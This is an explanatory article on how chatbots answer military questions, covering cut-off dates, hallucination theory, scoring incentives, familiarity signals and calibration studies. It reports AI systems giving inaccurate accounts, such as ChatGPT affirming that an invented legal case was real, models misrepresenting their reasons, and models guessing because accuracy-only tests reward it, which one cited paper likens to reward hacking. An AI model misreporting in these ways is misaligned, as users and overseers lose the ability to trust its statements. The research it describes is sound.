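# Asking chatbots what they know about military applications, and checking the answers

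## Three questions one can put to a chatbot about military matters

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, is a language model that its developer has further trained to hold conversations. People ask chatbots about almost every subject, including military ones, and the US armed forces now give their own staff versions of these products. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, runs a platform called GenAI.mil for this purpose. In a release on 31 August 2026 about the addition of Grok, the department reported over 1.7 million unique users since the platform's launch nine months earlier, out of more than 3 million personnel.

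That figure covers everyone who has ever used the platform. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary at the department, estimates that about half a million people use it almost daily, according to Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributes the much larger figure of over 2 million to the Pentagon's top AI officer. That is hard to reconcile with the total of 1.7 million users that Mazol gave in the same week, and the written release is safer to quote. On any of these counts, chatbot answers now go into a lot of military paperwork. They sometimes affect more than paperwork, as with the false report on a Chinese ship's cargo described in TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, which cites CNN.

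Someone who asks a chatbot "What do you know about military applications?" is asking three questions at once, and needs a different kind of record to settle each.

A question may ask what is true of a military subject. The answer is then a domain claim, a statement about the world. A harmless example is "Which part of the US Army writes its doctrine?" (doctrine is the body of published principles that guides how a force operates). The answer is the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate, and one can check it in the Army's own publications, whatever the chatbot is and however it works. Checking a claim about current doctrine requires the current edition, since a chatbot may rely on an old one. According to DefenseScoop's *Army says it’s using AI to help produce doctrine*, the Army has acknowledged that an AI tool used an outdated manual while writers were preparing a doctrine test, and that the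 mistake came to light only because the person making the test was an expert.

Someone using the same words may want to know how well the chatbot knows the subject. "How good is your knowledge of Army doctrine?" asks the chatbot to assess its own knowledge, and no manual contains the answer. A tester could settle it by giving the chatbot a good number of questions and marking its replies against answers taken beforehand from the current editions. The developer's documentation helps establish how recent the model's knowledge is, though a test is better for that too.

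Or the person may want to know whether armed forces use the chatbot itself, which calls for a self-report of use. The public record is clear for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* announced in February 2026 that the chatbot would be added to the military platform. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, from the department's own news service, confirmed the launch around the start of September and described a version called ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration. These records don't show whether the exact model that answers a member of the public also runs on the military platform. And because some military use is secret, the lack of a public announcement can't confirm a chatbot's "no" the way an announcement can confirm a "yes".

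### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, because the material for the answers comes from different places.

Most of a chatbot's knowledge of military matters comes from its training text. In pre-training, developers pass enormous quantities of text through a neural network, which consists of simple processing units arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake. The result is a base model with broad background knowledge, stored as patterns in the weights. The model has no internal documents to consult and normally no record of where a given fact came from.

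A base model continues text but doesn't yet behave like an assistant, so developers train it again on curated feedback and specialised data. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this stage fine-tuning, while other writers call it post-training. During this stage the model learns to behave like a chatbot, which includes answering in a certain tone, declining certain requests and giving a certain name when asked what it is.

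The software usually places a text called the system prompt before the user's question. The user does not normally see this text, which may state the product's name, the date and the developer's rules. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examined the date line in system prompts. Meta's Llama models come with a template that inserts a line giving December 2023 as the limit of the model's knowledge, directly above a line with today's date. Changing today's date to certain values lowered the Llama models' accuracy on standard tests by 10 percentage points or more, and in those cases between 11 and 52 per cent of the answers contained a refusal or an objection to the date. Four other templates also paired a cut-off line with a date, but the models that used them showed no statistically significant loss. The effect is therefore specific to particular models, but a user who cannot see the system prompt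 cannot tell whether it is affecting the answers.

Many chatbots also use retrieval: they fetch documents, from the web or a database, and the model reads them before it answers. An answer given without fetched documents is called a closed-book answer. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a small-scale example, Staff Sgt. Star, which answers Army recruiters' questions about waivers and procedures from a curated set of approved guidance. On a larger scale, the Department of War's digital and AI office has been moving a search tool with more than 50,000 defence policy documents into GenAI.mil, as CDAO (2026) announced in June. The department's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) claims that retrieval and web search "dramatically" reduce the risk of false answers, but gives no measurements. They plausibly help,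 but errors can still come from the choice of document, since a chatbot can fetch a superseded manual as easily as a current one.

The last factor is chance. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). The program then picks one at random, favouring likelier words, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers. Developers and testers can turn off the random choice and always take the likeliest word, which makes answers more repeatable but not more accurate.

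### Where the knowledge stops

A model's knowledge cut-off is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing, so it cannot give informed closed-book answers about later events. This limit affects what chatbots can report about their own military use. *FinCutBench* (2026), a test of how recent models' financial knowledge is, found that a Gemini model's knowledge ended in March 2026, as Google had stated. That model's training text could have included OpenAI's February announcement that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, but not the service's launch at the end of August. Without retrieval, its answer to "do the armed forces use ChatGPT?" would be out of date even if its reasoning were sound.

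Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, checked whether chatbots get their own cut-offs right, using a method that does not depend on what the models report. They collected 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, which nobody could have answered reliably before the event. They put them all to each model, had another model mark the answers from 0 to 2, and used a statistical procedure to find the dates at which the marks dropped sharply. Two human markers agreed closely with the automatic marking on a sample of 500 questions. The table compares three models. The first two dates for GPT-4o come from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), and the rest from Pęzik and colleagues.

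| Model | Cut-off the model gave | Cut-off the developer gave | When the marks dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

GPT-4o's answer about itself was correct. Grok-4's was a year off, although its developer's date was accurate. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, neither the model's answer nor the developer's date matched the measurement. These models are no longer new, but judging by these results, it seems sound to trust measurement most, then the developer's date, then the model's own answer.

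Even a correct cut-off date is a simplification. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice in the same study, in February 2023 and again in December 2024, which may mean that its developer added a smaller amount of newer text to an older collection. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, July 2025 for the training data and February 2025 for reliable knowledge. The measurement in *FinCutBench* agreed with the February date. The cut-off can also vary by subject. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes the cut-off that a developer reports from the effective cut-off for a particular resource. Its example is someone who takes tax advice from a model whose reported cut-off is 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022. Part of the cause is that web collections from a given date contain many older copies of the same pages. Military manuals, like tax codes, go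 through editions, and old editions stay online, so the same lag is likely there, though *Dated Data* did not measure it.

### False answers and missing answers

When a model lacks a fact, it may hallucinate, which means it makes a plausible statement that is false or has no support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn.

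Their explanation starts from pre-training. Suppose one uses a base model as a judge of single statements, and counts a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that generates only true statements would have to be good at this judging task, so failures at judging put a floor under failures at generating:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

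Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of statements it misjudges when half are valid and half are false ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The fraction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which the researchers argue is small after pre-training. For birthdays the fraction is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text offers no clue to a birthday, the model can only guess whether a given date is right, so err<sub>iiv</sub> approaches one half and the lower bound on err approaches 100 per cent. A related result covers facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

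Many military facts, like people's birthdays, can't be inferred from other facts. The name of a garrison's deputy commander in some past year, or the date of a minor regulation, may have appeared online only once. A model is much more likely to be right about the broad principles of doctrine, which recur in thousands of documents.

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who tune their models to such tests end up with models that guess.

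Abstention is declining to answer because the model does not know, while refusal is declining because the request is judged impermissible, whatever the model knows. A chatbot's refusal to answer a question about a weapon is therefore no evidence of whether its training included relevant text. Abstention and refusal are hard to tell apart from outside. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" where appropriate, and found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 per cent of questions about events after the last date at which its marks dropped. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 per cent of such questions, and its average mark on them was 0.19 out of 2. Claude's higher rate may not reflect a lack of knowledge, because developers sometimes train a model to decline questions about anything after an official date, even where its training included later text.

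### What one right answer is worth

People who test a chatbot's military knowledge usually ask a question they can already answer. A correct reply isn't enough to show that the model knows the subject, most obviously because the reply may be a guess.

A right answer is stronger evidence that a chatbot knows a fact when the answer is hard to guess. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of 2,226 financial facts, blind guessing would have produced about 27 per cent right answers. If a tester starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a model knows a given fact, and a model that knows the fact always answers correctly, one right answer to such a question should raise that estimate to about 79 per cent. A right answer to a yes-or-no question should raise it to 67 per cent, and an exact calendar date to over 99. Three lucky guesses in a row at 27 per cent happen only about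 one time in fifty, so a short series of questions is a much better test than a single one. Even a question about an exact date tests only one fact in the field.

A question may also contain its own answer. A chatbot can answer "Isn't it the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate that writes Army doctrine?" with just "yes", and a fluent paragraph after that can simply rearrange the questioner's words. It is easy to write such questions by accident. Pęzik and colleagues had a model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles, and one draft asked for the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, although the name is Spanish for "the fifth of May". They checked the drafts by hand and kept about a fifth.

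A chatbot with search can also answer correctly by finding the current manual and copying the relevant line. What it says about doctrine is then correct, and the user has the answer they needed. But that answer isn't evidence for the chatbot's claim to know doctrine well. To test that claim, one would have to turn the search off and ask again.

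## Where a chatbot's statements about its own knowledge come from

Even with search turned off, a chatbot may tell the user that it knows Army doctrine well. It generates that sentence word by word and has no list of what it knows to check. Such a claim can draw on six sources: training text about earlier AI systems, answers the developer trained it to give, the system prompt, pages retrieved when search is on, the current conversation, and internal signals that vary with how familiar a name is.

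The training text contains a great deal about AI systems, nearly all of it about systems older than the model. The model can learn from it what people have reported about chatbots in general, including which subjects earlier ones handled badly. It can't learn its own test results, because nobody had tested it when the text was written. An answer based on this text therefore describes earlier models. That may be why GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021 as its cut-off. The models behind the early ChatGPT had that cut-off, and many web pages repeated it.

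During post-training, developers can teach a model facts that no web page contains, such as the new model's name, as well as a general habit of caution. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) cites Google's report on its Gemma 2 models, which describes adding training examples that encourage a model to decline to answer, because this improved its scores for factual accuracy. Taught answers go out of date, however. A developer who finishes training a model in spring can't teach it which ministry will adopt it in autumn. And since no developer checks a model fact by fact, a taught warning about military subjects may be a policy that isn't based on any measurement of what the model knows.

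The system prompt is easier to update. Whoever runs the service can state in it that the chatbot is on a military platform, so the same model could describe its setting correctly on GenAI.mil and give a different answer on a public website. But the prompt contains only what someone wrote into it, and nobody can write down everything the weights hold.

Retrieved pages can supply recent announcements and published test results. They are the best of the six sources on whether armed forces use a product, and the user can read the same pages. But they may describe another version sold under the same name, and they can't show what the model would have answered without them.

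The conversation contains the model's earlier answers. If the user has just corrected three of them, that is evidence of a weak spot. But the model may also build on mistakes the user hasn't corrected. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that one "is a real case" and could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. The case did not exist, so the reply can't have come from looking it up.

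### Signals of familiarity

These five sources are all text that a person or program wrote. The remaining possibility is that something inside the model varies with whether it has the fact. There is good evidence for this, though mostly from questions about names.

Ferrando and colleagues looked for such signals in small models, chiefly Gemma 2. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the model for facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into components that each respond to a recognisable kind of input. Some components were active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James or *12 Angry Men*, and others almost only on unknown ones, such as the invented player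 Wilson Brown or a film called *20 Angry Men*.

The researchers then tested whether changing these components would change the answers to 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the "unknown" component, the smallest Gemma 2 model declined almost every question, and when they removed it from the weights, the model declined far fewer. Strengthening the "known" component made the model decline only slightly fewer questions overall, but it did make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. A larger Gemma model and a Llama model showed the same pattern more weakly. The components came from the base model, which had not yet been trained for conversation, so pre-training already produces a signal of familiarity. Fine-tuning seems to connect that signal to the answer "I don't know".

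*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces the connection in more detail in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It describes a group of "can't answer" components that seem to be active by default whenever the text has the form of a chat. A familiar name activates "known answer" components, which suppress this group. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him. When the researchers activated the "known answer" components during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

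The researchers acknowledge gaps in this account. They had to push the components much harder than the model does in normal operation, and activating the "unknown name" components was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

A model can recognise a name without having the fact the user wants, and it can then give a confident wrong answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Joshua Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team, the model declined. For Karpathy, several of the components that had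 marked Jordan as known were active, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. Once the model had started to answer, a famous paper on deep learning was a plausible guess. When the researchers damped the "known" components strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

The title of a well-known field manual is much like Karpathy's name. Thousands of documents mention it, but perhaps only one or two mention the page on which a particular edition defines a term. If the same mechanism applies here too, the title alone could suppress "I don't know", and the chatbot would give a page number as confidently as the title. This prediction comes from work on athletes and researchers and needs to be tested on military names.

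Fame doesn't explain every error of this kind. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used questions that offered two scientists as possible answers. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61 per cent of the questions, but in only 45 to 57 per cent of those where the models hallucinated, so the models were not simply picking the more famous scientist. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, in which familiarity affects whether the model answers and other factors determine what it answers.

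A model can also have the signal and make no use of it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four small Polish models on equal numbers of well-known, obscure and invented names. The models' internal activity distinguished well-known names from invented ones. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about people who don't exist, the models declined twice and hedged once. The internal activity also made it much harder to tell which answers about real people were right than which names were invented. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) examined Gemma-4-12B, which does decline without prompting. Changing the strength of one familiarity signal could raise the share of questions the model declined from 24 to 100 per cent for well-known names, or lower it from 73 per cent to zero for unknown ones. Whether the signal leads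 to "I don't know" in practice depends on how the developer trained the model.

### Why training favours an answer

Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why that training so often goes wrong starts from the link, already described, between judging statements and generating them. When the model is used as a judge, it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above one divided by the number of plausible false statements, and otherwise rejects it.

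Either kind of mistake by such a judge means that the model generates false statements. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a relatively high probability and so generates it relatively often. The judge may also reject a true statement because the model gives it too little probability. In a calibrated model, the low-probability statements together still receive as much probability as they do in the training text. The true ones are few and each is below the threshold, so they account for only a small part of this total, and nearly all of the rest goes to false statements.

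If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model with no other clue gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. When asked to judge whether a date is correct, it therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of a test in which half the statements are true. The lower bound on its error rate when it generates a date is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. Its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7 per cent.

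For collections of facts in which some appear exactly once, the full bound is

$$\text{err} \geq s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

and it holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once, and δ is again the miscalibration. The smallest number of wrong answers that any question has is m, which is 364 for birthdays. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated how much a sample had missed from the share of items in it that occurred only once. A model may well have memorised the facts it saw once. They matter because a large share of them suggests that the text lacks many others altogether.

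If a fifth of the birthdays in a calibrated model's training data appear only once, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8 per cent with a million such examples and 18 per cent with a hundred million. The familiar rule puts the minimum at a fifth because it leaves out the correction terms.

The proof also relies on strong assumptions: the training text contains no errors, each fact has one right answer and one way of writing it, and users ask the kinds of questions that the text contains. Relaxing these should make the problem worse, according to Kalai and colleagues. They also assume that no fact helps to predict another, which may overstate the problem, because a model can learn a pattern where one exists. *Innovation* (2026) points out a different limit in an earlier version of the theory, which counts whatever the source documents contain as a "fact", even a rule from a withdrawn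 manual.

How often a model produces false statements depends mostly on its calibration. In the simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), false output rose roughly in step with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. But giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training examples made the model less calibrated and, in some cases, halved its false output. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and that later training could remove many of them.

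They put much of the blame for its failure to do so on the scoring of tests. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, while a right answer still earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

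$$p - (1-p)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from giving it. This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). An answer held at 60 per cent confidence is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so abstaining is better. Under plain accuracy scoring the same guess is worth +0.6. The journal version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), calls tests that announce their penalties "open rubric" evaluations.

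In an OpenAI post about the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The table's three right-hand columns show those results under their scoring rule, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy only | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
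| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting even a twentieth of a point per error would reverse the order. The recalculated scores show the difference in errors that accuracy scoring leaves out, but they don't predict how the models would behave under such a penalty, because neither was told of one when it answered.

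The mathematics of the scoring rule is sound, but it is less certain how much of chatbots' guessing the scoring causes. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the theory includes both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess, but doesn't separate them empirically. Human preferences may add to the problem, since the people whose ratings guide post-training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025).

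Some researchers have already changed the rewards used in training. TruthRL, an existing method described in *CalibraRL* (2026), rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and treats abstention as neutral. Rewards can also encourage too much abstention. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examined schemes that reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Under some of these schemes, a wrong answer could earn more than an attempt at a right one, and models learned to abstain because abstaining counted as a wrong answer. A chatbot's modesty about military history could come from this sort of training, in which case it would be weak evidence of gaps in the chatbot's knowledge.

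### Can a model explain itself?

A user who doubts an answer about doctrine may ask the chatbot how it knows. Sarkar argues that the reply isn't an explanation in the sense the user expects. The program produces it by running again and predicting more text, without examining the training data, weights or internal activity behind the original answer. Asking for the answer and the reasons in one message doesn't help, because the reasons are still predicted text. Sarkar calls such replies "exoplanations" because they are outside the process they are supposed to describe.

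Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But its internal activity showed that one path had estimated the sum as roughly 92 while another had worked out that the last digit had to be 5, and that the model had combined the two. According to the researchers, the model learned to describe addition from descriptions in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process of adjusting its weights.

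However, Sarkar's argument rests on a condition that is doubtful within a single conversation. A language model's attention layers move information between positions in the text, so internal activity from earlier words can affect later ones. The work on familiarity shows that "I don't know" can depend on an internal state of the model. This access to internal states is patchy, as the arithmetic example shows, and it doesn't extend to the training documents, which the model normally has no record of.

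A self-report can also be right without any such access. GPT-4o gave its own cut-off date correctly, most likely because OpenAI had taught it the date or put it in the system prompt. Similarly, a developer could test a model on military subjects, find it weak on supply regulations and train it to warn users of that weakness. The warning would be useful even though it would not be grounded in Sarkar's sense. Training can also make self-reports match a model's performance without anyone writing the answers, if it rewards the model for stating confidence that matches its results.

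So the accuracy of a given kind of self-report has to be tested. Most of the studies Sarkar cites found that models fail to explain their own output, and some found that they systematically misrepresent the reasons for it. In an exception he cites, *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT judge whether reviews were positive or negative and list the words that had decided its judgment. By Sarkar's account, its lists performed about as well as LIME, a standard technique that estimates from outside the model which parts of an input affected the output.

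A developer can teach a chatbot to state its training cut-off correctly, because the developer can look up the date. But usually nobody, including the developer, has worked out how the model arrived at a particular sentence about military doctrine, so there was no correct answer to teach.

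## Experiments on whether models know what they know

A chatbot's stated probability is easier to check than its explanation. If it gives each of its answers about Army regulations an 80 per cent chance of being right, a tester can mark a hundred of them and see whether about 80 are right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested models this way in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Large models gave fairly accurate probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer, which worked well on familiar kinds of question but gave less reliable probabilities on new kinds. Later studies, with much more capable models, have mostly had less encouraging results.

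### Calibration and discrimination

A model can "know what it knows" in two senses, and it can do well in one while failing in the other. Calibration means that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a chatbot states 90 per cent confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 points. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. If the chatbot had stated 70 per cent confidence in each answer, it would have been well calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't have helped the user find the 30 mistakes.

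The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, for instance in steps of ten points, and compares confidence with results in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, B is the number of groups and n<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in group b. The share of answers in group b that are right is acc(b), and the model's average stated confidence across all answers in that group is conf(b). Suppose a model is 20 points too confident when it states 90 per cent confidence and 20 points too cautious when it states 50 per cent, and it states each equally often. Its average confidence matches its average accuracy, but its calibration error is 0.2.

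Researchers mostly measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the model stated higher confidence on a randomly chosen question it got right than on a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one.

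A chatbot might claim 90 per cent confidence in 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60 per cent in another 50, of which 25 are right. It is ten points too confident in both groups, so its calibration error is 0.1, and its AUROC is about 0.66. A user who knew this could subtract ten points from every figure and bring the calibration error to zero. The AUROC would stay at about 0.66, because the subtraction doesn't change how the answers rank. A user can therefore correct for steady overconfidence once someone has measured it, but not for weak discrimination.

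### Predicting success before trying

In most studies of confidence, a model rates an answer it has already given. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models predict their success before answering. This is closer to what a user wants to know when asking "How good is your knowledge of Army doctrine?", since the user hasn't yet asked any specific questions about doctrine.

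The first experiment used 1,140 short programming tasks from the BigCodeBench collection. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated how likely they were to solve each task in a single attempt, and attempted the tasks in separate runs. The instructions warned that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Despite the warning, every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

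In the Llama and GPT families, newer and larger models did not tend to do better at this. Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable, and their discrimination seemed to improve too, but most of them still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models. The researchers switched off the private reasoning that some models do before answering, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting the result.

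The second experiment tested whether models become more careful after failing. Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts for programming tasks. Accepting a contract earned a dollar if the solution worked and cost a dollar if it didn't, and the model could see its earlier decisions and their results. The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed (they adjusted the sets slightly for two models released later). There are 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, and the experiment used each one once. A model that could tell the two kinds of task apart would accept only the solvable half and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average.

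GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as its failures mounted, and its profits rose. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, as a perfect predictor would. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. At the ninth contract, every model still predicted success more than half the time, although it could solve only half the tasks in the series.

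The models that earned more did so mainly by declining more contracts. Their discrimination improved only slightly, and Sonnet 3.5's didn't improve at all. The researchers found that each model's decisions were close to rational given the probabilities it stated, but also risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence led it to decline many more contracts. Similarly, a chatbot that a user corrects several times in a conversation about military history might become more cautious in general without getting better at telling which of its remaining answers are wrong.

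The third experiment used longer tasks. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each of which requires fixing a reported bug in existing software. Models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, for example to run a command or a test, and had to estimate their chance of success again after every call. The researchers expected the predictions to improve as the models became familiar with a task.

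Most models' estimates of whether they would succeed did not improve as they worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination, meaning how well their estimates separated those tasks from the ones they would fail. But their confidence also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail, and late in the work their discrimination was worse than at the start. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, discriminated significantly better after handing in their work than in their first estimate. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

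These tasks all involved writing code and had no human baseline, and the results may not apply to factual knowledge. Barkan and colleagues cite earlier work by Cash and colleagues in which language models predicted their own accuracy at trivia and interpreting drawings about as well as people did, or better. An officer's estimate of his own knowledge of doctrine might therefore deserve some scepticism too.

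### Predicting their own behaviour

A user may want more from a chatbot than a probability, such as an explanation of what would have changed its answer. That explanation is a prediction about the model's behaviour, so researchers can test it without settling whether the model has any insight into its own workings.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and a clinician asks what would have to be different for it to predict low risk. The model answers that a pressure of 110 would have been enough. This explanation is valid if the model predicts low risk when given the same patient with a pressure of 110 in a new conversation. It is also minimal if no smaller change would have been enough. An answer of 80 could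 be valid but tell the clinician very little about the pressure at which the model's prediction changes.

The researchers tested seven models on simplified data about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset had two to four features and contained every combination of their values, for a total of 1,600 to 1,936 cases. The researchers could therefore record a model's prediction for every possible case and calculate the smallest change to the case that would alter the prediction.

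When the researchers asked only for a change that would alter the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a working change every time, but on house prices it overshot the necessary change by an average of 42 per cent of the distance between the two most different cases in the data. When asked how a house would have to differ for the model to value it above $1.5 million, o3 returned the largest house in the data, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, 46 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models mostly gave one that was too small to work. On the income data, the average share of changes that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent. No model found the exact minimum more than 32 per cent of the time on any of the three datasets.

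The researchers reworded the request in twenty ways for a Llama model on house prices, and it made little difference. Unstable predictions could not explain the failures either. In a test of the same model on incomes, 91 per cent of the explanations that had failed also failed under all fifty rewordings of the prediction task. Mayne adds in a plain-language summary that the models' written reasoning contained no attempt to work out how they would respond to the changed case. Telling them to do so had a negligible effect. He suggests that ordinary training does little to make a model learn about its own behaviour, because it rewards predicting the outside world.

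Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, extended this approach to nine types of question. Five concern changes to a prompt:

- whether a given change would alter the model's answer
- how often it would do so
- which of three changes would be likeliest to do so
- which part of the prompt affects the answer most
- what change the model itself would write to alter the answer

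In the other four, the model predicts its full output, predicts how often some feature will appear in that output, predicts how likely it is to answer correctly, or recalls how confident it was in an answer. In the question about accuracy, unlike in Barkan and colleagues' version, the model is normally given the correct answer. The question tests whether the model can predict its own behaviour, and a model could do well on it without knowing much about the subject.

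To score the replies, the researchers ran the model several times on the original task and recorded what it did. In one case they asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its code for a small programming problem was to use any of a list of common functions. It answered 92 per cent, but only one of five samples did. For questions with a numerical answer the score is one minus the squared error, so this reply scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.48. In another case they added a misleading statement to a school mathematics problem. GPT-5.5 had answered 623 without the statement, but with it answered 622 in nine of ten runs. When they asked whether the statement would change its answer, it said no.

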